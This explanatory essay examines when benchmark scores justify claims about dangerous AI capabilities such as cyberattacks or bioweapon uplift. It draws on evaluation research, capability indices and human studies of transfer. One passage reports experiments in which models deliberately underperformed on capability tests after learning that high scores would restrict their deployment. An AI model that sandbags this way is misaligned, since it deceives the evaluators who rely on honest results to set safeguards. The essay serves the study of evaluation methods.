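# When narrow task success predicts broad dangerous capability and when it does not

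## From a test result to a claim about what an AI system can do

Capability evaluation is testing an AI model to find out what it can do. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do it, as do government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They give a model tasks, each a well-defined piece of work with a way to score it. Often they collect the tasks into a benchmark, a fixed set on which they can score and compare many models. But they usually want to know whether the model has some broader capability than any benchmark covers. A capability is the ability to succeed across a stated range of tasks and conditions, and testers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from scores. When the capability is a dangerous one, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, developers and governments use that inference to decide which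 models to release and under what safeguards.

### Four claims from one score

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a model that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standardized test set. Someone who sees that result might draw any of these claims from it, in widening order:

1. The model will do about as well on other questions from the same set.
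2. It can do other security tasks, such as finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program.
3. It can carry out a complete cyberattack.
4. It makes a particular actor, say a small criminal group, more dangerous.

The claim about other questions from the same set needs only statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that are sufficient together: the test questions are independent of the model (so it has not trained on them), they are drawn at random from one pool, and there are enough of them. The number of questions is easy to check. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way on 100 questions, and about three on 1,000. Independence is harder to guarantee, since many benchmarks are on the public internet, which models train on. Random sampling can also go wrong, even when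 researchers are careful. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a team that rebuilt ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, using the original method for collecting pictures. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the team attributed to subtle differences between the two collections. The models' ranking stayed the same, so a ranking can hold on a new test set even when the scores change.

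To infer that the model can do other security tasks, one has to assume that those tasks draw on whatever produced the 60% score. The score fits "good at security" and "good at recalling well-known facts about security" equally well, and more questions of the same kind will not tell the two apart. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise.

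A different kind of task can help, as can a theory of what the ability consists of. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on such a theory, usually without stating it. A plain average, for example, treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, the statistics behind many adaptive school tests, gives each test-taker an ability θ and puts the chance of a right answer at σ(aθ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how strongly the question depends on the ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the overall ability with a list of skills that a test-taker has or lacks, and a question may need several at once. If a single ability explains the 60%, middling results on other security tasks are a fair guess. If a list of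 skills explains it, the model may have all the skills needed for some questions and none of those needed for the rest, and its result on a new task depends on which skills that task needs.

A complete attack strings many tasks together, so the claim about attacks also needs an assumption about how successes combine. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and the model succeeds at each with probability 0.6. With one try per step, it completes the attack with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With five independent tries per step, it passes each step 99% of the time and completes the attack 90% of the time. Which figure is more accurate depends on whether the model detects its failures before the defenders do, and on whether retrying can work, since a model that lacks the skill for a step will fail however often it tries. The model also has to work out what the steps are, which a set of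 questions doesn't test.

Testers can measure whole attacks in a simulated network, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and completed the full simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, never completed the attack. Mythos Preview's success rate on the full attack could not have been worked out from its success rate on the puzzles.

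A claim that a model makes a particular actor more capable compares what that actor can do with and without it, so a high score for the model alone does not establish the claim. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as what a model adds beyond the conventional tools people already have, measured as performance with the model divided by performance without it. If 20% of novices finish a task with a search engine and 30% finish it when they also have the model, the ratio is 1.5. If nobody finishes without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as grounds for the highest level of scrutiny. Inferring uplift from a test result therefore requires an assumption about who the actor is and what that actor can already do. A model that can run an attack alone may add little for an intelligence service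 that already runs such attacks, while a weaker model may supply the one thing a beginner was missing.

Good evidence for each step may still not support the final claim. Reynolds gives an invented case from legal work. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant texts are provided. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a research product. Both findings could be true and a fifth of the final memos could still be defective, because the product overlooks a controlling precedent in a fifth of cases and neither study tested for omissions. The same problem can arise in security work, where one team may score a model on its own on questions while another watches people use a product with search and tools added.

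### Thresholds and proxy tasks

Much of this testing is used to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards or other measures apply. In April 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category and introduced deployment safeguards and a Trusted Access programme. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. Companies' policies differ, but the underlying procedure is much the same. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes it in four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe or cheap tasks that stand in for dangerous or costly ones), and try to get the model to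 do them. If it can, they take some action, such as holding back the release.

Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen, because a trial with volunteers would put lives at risk and, if it worked, would leave behind a recipe. It would also conflict with the Biological Weapons Convention and the national laws that implement it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example of a substitute, which is to test whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesize a pathogen. Time is another reason to use substitutes. Large studies with human participants can take months, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, and new models arrive faster than that.

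Question sets are the easiest proxies to run. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which consists of public multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The survey contrasts such question sets with tests in which a model must complete a task in a monitored environment, and treats completion as the proper way to establish a capability. Results from medicine give a reason for this preference. Leading models can pass medical exams, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

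### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

Barnett and Thiergart call success on a task a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least that much. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model. The prompting, tools, extra attempts or training they use to do so are called elicitation, which can change a result greatly. In tests on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error. After Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

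A model may also deliberately score below its ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

How much a failed test should count depends on how good the elicitation was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability. If the testers' methods would bring out the ability nine times in ten when it is there, a failed test should lower that estimate to about 9%. If their methods would bring it out only three times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 41%. Testers rarely know how reliably their methods bring out an ability. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that current methods cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities at all.

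For deliberate misuse by people, however, Barnett and Thiergart accept a more modest standard, which is that testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the ability. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outdo amateurs but doubted that they could match a hostile state, and they did not think that the evaluations of the time met even the modest standard. This standard seems a better guide to practice than the flat statement about upper bounds, because a failure after long and skilled elicitation is still evidence about what a lone amateur could get from the model.

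Success can also mislead. On questions with four possible answers, a model that knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 60%. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the intended work. Success also sets a lower bound only on the model's ability at the tested task, which is usually a proxy for the harmful one. As Barnett and Thiergart note, failure at a proxy supports a claim of safety only if the proxy is necessary for the harm, with no other route around it. To argue from success that a model is dangerous, the proxy has to be close to sufficient. Few tasks meet both conditions. Basic programming is necessary for many cyberattacks but far from sufficient for a serious one, so failure at it would be informative, while success is only weak evidence of danger. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for tests that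 could "rule in" a serious risk as well as rule it out. It expected that this would take tasks that challenge world-class experts and last for days or more.

### Transfer and correlation

People often confuse transfer between two tasks with correlation. Task A transfers to task B if practice on A improves performance on B, and the two are correlated if those who are good at A tend to be good at B. Anthropic was describing transfer when it wrote that any skill Claude Opus 5 had at cyber tasks probably came from general gains, since it had not trained the model specifically for such tasks. A tester who wants to predict a hacking score from an inexpensive programming test needs only the correlation, at least until a developer trains specifically on that test.

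A small example with five invented models shows how correlation works.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | B as predicted from A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 35 | +15 |
| 5 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The average score on B is 30. The variance measures how widely the scores spread around that average. It is the average squared distance from 30, which here is 200. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 14 points and is a typical distance from the average. Correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when a straight line based on A predicts B no better than the average of B does. Here it is 0.5, so the best guess for a model one standard deviation above average on A is half a standard deviation above average on B. The predictions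 in the table follow this rule, and their average squared error is 150. That is 50 less than the variance of 200, so statisticians say that A explains 25% of the variance in B. For straight-line predictions, this share is always the square of the correlation. It can sound more impressive than it is, because the typical error falls only from 14 points to 12.

Chess illustrates why the two questions should be kept separate. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Reasoning therefore explains about 6% of the variance in chess skill. If both follow a bell curve, the better reasoner of two people picked at random will be the better player about 58% of the time. The correlation was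 0.32 in samples of young people and 0.11 in samples of adults. Some of that drop may have occurred because the adults were all ranked players with fairly similar ratings, and a correlation shrinks when the people in a sample differ little.

Chess lessons, by contrast, do little for reasoning. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, averaged the experiments on children and found that those who took lessons scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests, or about five points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. But only one study gave the comparison group another activity to guard against gains from novelty or high expectations, and its chess group led by only 0.10 standard deviations, or 1.5 points. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) report a randomized trial with more than 4,000 children in England that found no effect on mathematics, reading or science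 scores. The children had 30 hours of lessons at school, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, and the evaluators looked for effects a year after the lessons had ended. The trial cannot exclude every benefit, because it used school tests and 30 hours is not long. Still, the most likely explanation is the one Sala and Gobet prefer, that people who reason well are more likely to take up chess and to excel at it.

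A real correlation can still be too weak to use. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest relying on a proxy task only if it explains more than 25% of the variance in performance on similar tasks, in data not used to fit the prediction. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5, which reasoning tests would not reach as a proxy for chess.

There are three views of how far an AI model's score on one task indicates a dangerous capability. One is that a single general ability lies behind most scores, so a strong result on one demanding benchmark is evidence about nearly all the others. Another is that skills are specific, so testers have to examine each dangerous skill separately. The third is that danger depends on the steps an actor cannot complete without help, so a model's average over many tasks matters less than whether it can get someone past those steps.

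## The view that one general ability makes a single score informative

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, explained it by a single general ability that every test draws on to some degree. The pattern has held up for more than a century. According to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, mental tests of many kinds correlate with one another at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and researchers have found the same pattern across cultures and even in dogs and orangutans.

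If AI models show this pattern for the same reason, a score on one good test is evidence about untested abilities, including those too dangerous to test.

### The one-factor model

The arithmetic is simplest if each score is a distance from the average, in standard deviations. Spearman's idea then becomes:

score = λ × g + s

Here g is the test-taker's general ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on g, and s is the part specific to the test, such as a special skill or luck on the day. The specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another.

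The correlation between two tests is the average, over all test-takers, of one score times the other. Multiplying the two equations gives four terms. Three contain a specific part and average to zero. The fourth is λ₁λ₂g², and g² averages 1 because g is also measured in standard deviations. So the correlation is the product of the loadings.

Two tests with loadings of 0.9 therefore correlate at 0.81, and each explains about 66% of the variance in the other. If one loading drops to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the shared variance to 20%, below the 25% that Vaccaro and colleagues would require of a proxy task. The drop is the same whichever test has the low loading. An excellent measure of general ability will therefore be a poor predictor of a dangerous task that depends mostly on something else, as will a narrow test that depends little on general ability when the dangerous task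 depends on it heavily.

Averaging many tests solves half of this problem because the specific parts tend to cancel, which is the case for building one index out of many benchmarks. The average of ten tests with loadings of 0.7 correlates with g at about 0.95. That average would correlate at 0.86 with a dangerous task whose loading is 0.9, compared with 0.63 for any single test. If the dangerous task's loading were 0.5, the average would correlate with it at 0.48, and adding more tests could not raise the correlation above the task's own loading of 0.5.

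A loading of 0.7 is realistic for people. It implies that tests correlate at 0.49 with each other and that general ability accounts for 49% of the variance in each. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as the usual share for the general factor (g), the single statistical dimension that captures most of what the tests have in common. The one-factor model is still an approximation. Verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than g alone would explain, and the standard theory of human intelligence places about 16 broad abilities beneath g.

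### Why tests correlate

Positive correlations among scores on different tests don't prove that a general ability exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the general factor, a well-established statistical summary of these correlations, from general ability as their cause, which many psychologists doubt. Spearman thought of the cause as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers proposed the speed or efficiency of the brain.

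The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlap in the abilities that tests draw on could produce the same correlations. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small, independent elements and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 elements, half of what each one draws on, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, much as scores on real tests do. A one-factor model will fit these scores well even though there is no general ability.

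Two more recent theories also don't assume a single cause. In mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary learns more arithmetic from the textbook. In process overlap theory, most tests require some of the same general-purpose processes, such as attention, along with others specific to verbal or spatial tests.

It matters little which of these theories is right when predicting one test score from another in a stable population, but it matters a lot when the population changes, and developers redesign AI models every few months. If something inside the models works like a general ability, raising it should raise every score, and the correlations should hold under a new training method. But the scores may also correlate because companies train models on much the same internet text and increase all the training inputs together.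 In that case, a company that added a lot of computer code and nothing else could improve one group of scores without improving the rest, and the correlation testers had relied on would weaken or vanish.

Krakauer found a hint that this has happened. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most. On four benchmarks, that combination accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for only 64% among models from September 2024 on, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

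### General tests and job performance

Like AI testers, employers want to use a short test to predict performance on complicated work, and psychologists have spent decades checking how well such tests work. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized the research in 1998 and put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. For work-sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the job, they put it at 0.54. This supports the general view, since questions that had nothing to do with the job predicted performance almost as well as a trial of the job.

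Those figures include statistical corrections, however. One adjusts for a narrow range of ability, which may also have lowered the correlation among adult chess players. Employers tend to hire high scorers and can observe only the people they hire, so researchers scale the correlation up to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier reviews had scaled it up too far, because many of the underlying studies tested people who already had the job and had usually not been chosen by that test. The revised estimates were 0.31 for general ability and 0.33 for work samples. Structured interviews, which put the same job-related questions to every applicant, had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

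Critics have replied that the new figures are too low because they leave out the correction, and that they don't account for job complexity. The dispute is unresolved, and its outcome matters a great deal because a correlation of 0.51 explains 26% of the variance in job performance, while one of 0.31 explains about 10%. If the test has a loading of 0.9 on general ability, a correlation of 0.31 implies that job performance has a loading of only about 0.34.

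In both sets of estimates, a general mental test predicts job performance about as well as a sample of the work does, but less well than the correlations between mental tests might lead people to expect. Job performance also depends on things such as motivation and colleagues, which no mental test measures. AI models may be easier to predict in one respect, because they differ in ability far more than applicants for the same job do, and a wider range of ability produces higher correlations.

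### From a few components to one scale

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tried to predict how AI models would do at complicated tasks from their scores on simple ones. Until then, researchers had mostly made such forecasts from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. That works within one family of models, but different companies get different results from the same amount of compute.

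Ruan and colleagues analysed the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks, which covered areas such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, scores on the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

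Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve that turned the three components into a score on some harder task. They fitted it on weaker models and checked it on stronger ones. In one test they used AgentBench, a benchmark on which a model has to take many actions in a row, and set aside the top tenth of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The curve predicted their scores accurately even though every model used to fit it was much weaker. In May 2024 they also published forecasts for tasks at which models had seemed to improve suddenly, such as multiplying two-digit numbers. They checked these forecasts against 20 newer models in September, and the forecasts held up well.

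This result is attractive to anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, because it means they could forecast a capability before a model has it. But it isn't quite evidence for one general ability, because the forecasts used three components, and programming scores counted heavily in predicting agent performance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also argues that the first component is largely a stand-in for model size.

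The models of early 2024 are now long out of date, and so are most of the benchmarks, on which newer models score close to 100%. That creates a practical problem for anyone who wants to follow general ability over time, since old and new models have often taken none of the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved it by assuming outright that each model has a single capability. Their formula is the one from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

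score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope α sets how fast the score rises as capability increases relative to difficulty.

An invented example shows how this links models that share no test. Two benchmarks both have a slope of 2. Model A scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easier benchmark, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. B scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark must be one unit more difficult. Model C has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 88%, which puts it one unit above B and two above A. The formula therefore gives C an expected score of 98% on the easier benchmark.

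Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Real scores never match the predictions exactly, so a program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would change no prediction, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. They used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, and fixed its slope at 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

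Ho and colleagues then compared these capability estimates with models' time horizons, which hadn't been used to produce them. A model's time horizon, as estimated by the AI testing organization METR, is how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model starts to fail too often. The researchers fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median explained 62%. A few, including the well-known programming test SWE-bench Verified, did worse than guessing the average. Some of the agreement must come from both measures rising as models get newer, but that applies to the single benchmarks too. An index should have this kind of advantage if the averaging argument is right.

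Ho and colleagues say that one number doesn't fully describe a model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, but they did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These gaps are evidence of what each company has concentrated on. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) also found a single dominant factor in a July 2026 leaderboard, but several factors together predicted held-out benchmarks slightly better than one did.

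### How researchers use the index in 2026

The research group Epoch AI, where several of the Rosetta Stone researchers work, publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the index, which gives each model a range of plausible values. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Benchmarks still differ in how quickly scores rise with the index, as well as in difficulty. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of reasoning puzzles) are equally difficult, but a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

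Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and uses it mainly to track the pace of progress. For each benchmark, it publishes a curve that converts an index value into an expected score. But it warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field.

In April 2026, Anthropic described its own version, built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The company wanted to see whether its progress was speeding up, because a large acceleration could indicate that AI was doing much of the research. In the period leading up to Claude Mythos Preview, the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research. It also acknowledged that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely, and that another reasonable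 choice of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

### Dangerous capabilities and the general score

A general score can help predict danger only if dangerous capabilities follow the general scale too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that they do. Ren and colleagues wanted to find out which safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They computed a first principal component from 12 ordinary benchmarks, and it accounted for about 71% of the variance among the 26 chat models. They then correlated each model's position on that component with its score on various safety tests, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark.

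General capability correlated with scores on the dangerous-knowledge tests at −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for computer security. The correlations are negative because the study scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. Models with more general capability strongly tended to know more about dangerous subjects. Ordinary benchmarks in the study correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. On the one-factor model, that implies a typical loading of about 0.82, so the questions about weapons behaved much like any other test of general capability.

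Ren and colleagues also measured how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. The correlations between this resistance and general capability were between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models resisted somewhat less well, but general capability explained little of the difference between models. A model's general score was therefore weak evidence about how easily someone could get it to share dangerous knowledge, even though a high score was strong evidence that it had such knowledge.

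Even the strong correlations leave room for error. If 0.86 behaves like an ordinary correlation, predictions of a model's dangerous knowledge from its general score will typically be off by about half a standard deviation. If the errors are also normally distributed, a model predicted to be half a standard deviation above some worrying level will actually be below it about one time in six.

Since then, researchers have built indices for particular dangers. The general Epoch index contains almost no hacking tests, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an early version with about fifteen benchmarks, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Those benchmarks mostly test whether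 a model can write code that exploits a known flaw. Epoch AI was much less sure how far Mythos Preview had advanced at finding flaws, because every available benchmark for that was already too easy.

Someone who holds the general view can accept all of this and still track danger with one index. For each dangerous-capability test, they would estimate the index value at which models start to succeed, as Epoch AI's curves do for ordinary benchmarks, and then watch how fast the best models approach it. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the leading models were gaining about 0.55 units a year on their scale. If the best model was 0.55 units below the level needed to score 50% on a test, there would therefore have been about a year to prepare safeguards before models reached that score. Testers would also need to run fewer dangerous-capability tests on each new model. A result far below what the index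 predicts would be useful too, because it could mean that the testers had elicited the model's abilities poorly or that the model was holding back.

The plan works best for general-purpose models trained in familiar ways. It could miss a model trained mainly on virology, whose index value might stay low while its dangerous knowledge grew. The biggest gap in the case is how strongly the ability to cause harm depends on general capability. Ren and colleagues showed that answers to multiple-choice questions about weapons depend heavily on it, but they did not measure whether the same is true of guiding a person through months of laboratory work. If that ability's loading on the general factor is closer to 0.5 than to 0.9, a better index would not compensate for the weaker relationship.

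## The view that skills are specific and each must be tested

If skills are specific, a high score is good evidence about the tested task and similar tasks, but weak evidence about everything else. Most of the support for this view comes from more than a century of experiments on people. These experiments measure transfer, which is the effect of learning one task on performance in another, whereas the case for one general ability rests largely on correlations. Psychologists call transfer near if the two tasks are closely related and far if they share little. Gobet and Sala give an example in *Cognitive training*: studying algebra would produce near transfer if it helped with geometry and far transfer if it helped with Chinese.

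### Practice that stayed narrow

Around 1900, many teachers defended Latin and other hard subjects by arguing that they strengthened attention and reasoning in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea by having five people practise marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s. Before and after the practice, the participants also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every A on a sheet of 500 capitals. They got better at the practised task, but only part of the gain carried over to the other tasks, and speed improved more readily than accuracy. Some of the gain in speed would have happened without the practice, since eight people who took three of the tests twice, with no practice in between, needed 5% to 14% less time the second time.

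Another participant, W, spent about 250 minutes marking verbs. W's time fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W took almost as long as before and made 50 errors, up from 15. Individual records varied a lot, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned readers not to take any one too seriously.

They argued that practice on one task helps with another only through the "identical elements" the two tasks share. The details of the experiment fit this explanation. Among the five people who had practised on e and s, accuracy improved most for the pairs s–p and e–r, on pages laid out like the practice pages. Each pair shares a letter with the practised one.

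Chess players' memory is narrow in the same way. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With about 25 pieces in positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner did on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces and had no better memory in general.

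Three players is a tiny sample, and a later study contradicted part of the result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reported that stronger players also recall random positions better than weaker players do. This is a limited problem for the theory, because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them by chance in almost any arrangement.

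Similar results come from other fields, some of them closer to what AI models do. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a study in which experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a short program, but only six when the lines were out of order. In another study, people learned both go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. They then saw the same position twice, the second time turned on its side and with the colours swapped so that they wouldn't recognise it. They recalled nearly twice as many of the patterns that mattered for whichever game they thought they were looking at.

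The most extreme case is in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon, who was also the subject of the experiment. A researcher read out digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. He started with a normal span of seven digits and reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. The highest spans in the literature at the time were around 20. But when the researchers gave him letters instead, his span fell back to about six.

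Faloon was a keen runner who had learned to hear groups of digits as race times. To him, 3492 was 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. Letters don't form race times, so the method was useless for them. The researchers taught Faloon's system to a second person, who reached 68 digits. At the time, some psychologists regarded memory span as a basic measure of intelligence, but anyone who saw only Faloon's digit score would have badly misjudged his other abilities.

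### Knowledge that people have but don't use

People can also fail to apply what they know to a new problem. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

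Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. He sends small groups down many roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. According to a summary of this and later experiments by Pedone and colleagues (2001), about 10% of people found the solution without the story and about 30% found it after reading the story. Roughly another 50% found it once the researchers told them to use the story.

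So about half the participants remembered what they needed and could apply it, but didn't connect a military story with a medical problem. This complicates the view that skills are specific, because a failure to transfer doesn't always mean that the ability is missing. Likewise, an AI model that fails a task may succeed after one sentence of advice, which a malicious user might well supply. A test can also overestimate a model's ability if the wording of a question contains a hint that nobody would provide in practice.

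### Nine ways in which two tasks can differ

"Near" and "far" are vague words for the distance between tasks. The psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that researchers had disagreed about far transfer for a century partly because they meant different things by it. They listed nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the one a person learned, three about what the person learned and six about the setting.

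Their scheme also applies to a pair of AI tasks. A model might have to explain why a polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, has produced nothing, either in a multiple-choice test or while advising someone at a laboratory bench.

| Dimension | Multiple-choice question | Laboratory bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Judging which explanation is likeliest | Planning and adapting a procedure |
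| Measure of performance | Right or wrong | Whether the reaction works, and after how many attempts |
| Memory demands | Recognizing the cause in a list | Noticing the problem and recalling possible causes |
| Knowledge domain | Molecular biology | Molecular biology |
| Physical context | Text on a screen | A particular room, with its own equipment and supplies |
| Time | One answer, at once | Several days, with waits between attempts |
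| Purpose | Passing a test | Getting a usable product |
| Social context | The model alone | A person who describes what they see and may misunderstand the advice |
| Modality | Reading | Photographs, speech and handling of materials |

Only the knowledge domain is the same. A tester who judges distance by subject would call this near transfer, while someone who looks at the other rows might call it far. Memory demands deserve particular attention because printing the right answer among four options works much like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment. The scheme has no weights, so it cannot combine the nine differences into one distance. Only trials in real laboratories can show which of them matter.

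### What brain training does and doesn't improve

Cognitive training has become a multi-billion-dollar industry, according to Gobet and Sala. Its selling point is far transfer. Companies offer exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, in the hope that they will also improve reasoning and schoolwork.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combines the evidence on this in a second-order meta-analysis. An ordinary meta-analysis averages many studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. A second-order meta-analysis averages meta-analyses and checks whether they differ by more than chance. This one covered 332 samples and 21,968 people. The study measured near transfer as the effect of working-memory training on other memory tests. It measured far transfer as the effect of working-memory exercises, video games,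 music, chess and "exergames", which combine physical exercise with cognitive games, on tests of anything else, such as reasoning or language.

Such training can look better than it is. As with the chess lessons, some of the gain may come from novelty or high expectations, which studies can guard against with an active control group that does some other demanding activity. Publication bias can also inflate the apparent benefit, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. This matters most for small studies, which need a large effect to get a convincing result. Sala and colleagues corrected for publication bias mainly by plotting each study's result against its imprecision, fitting a line, and extending it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

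The table gives the average gain over the comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Studies included | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
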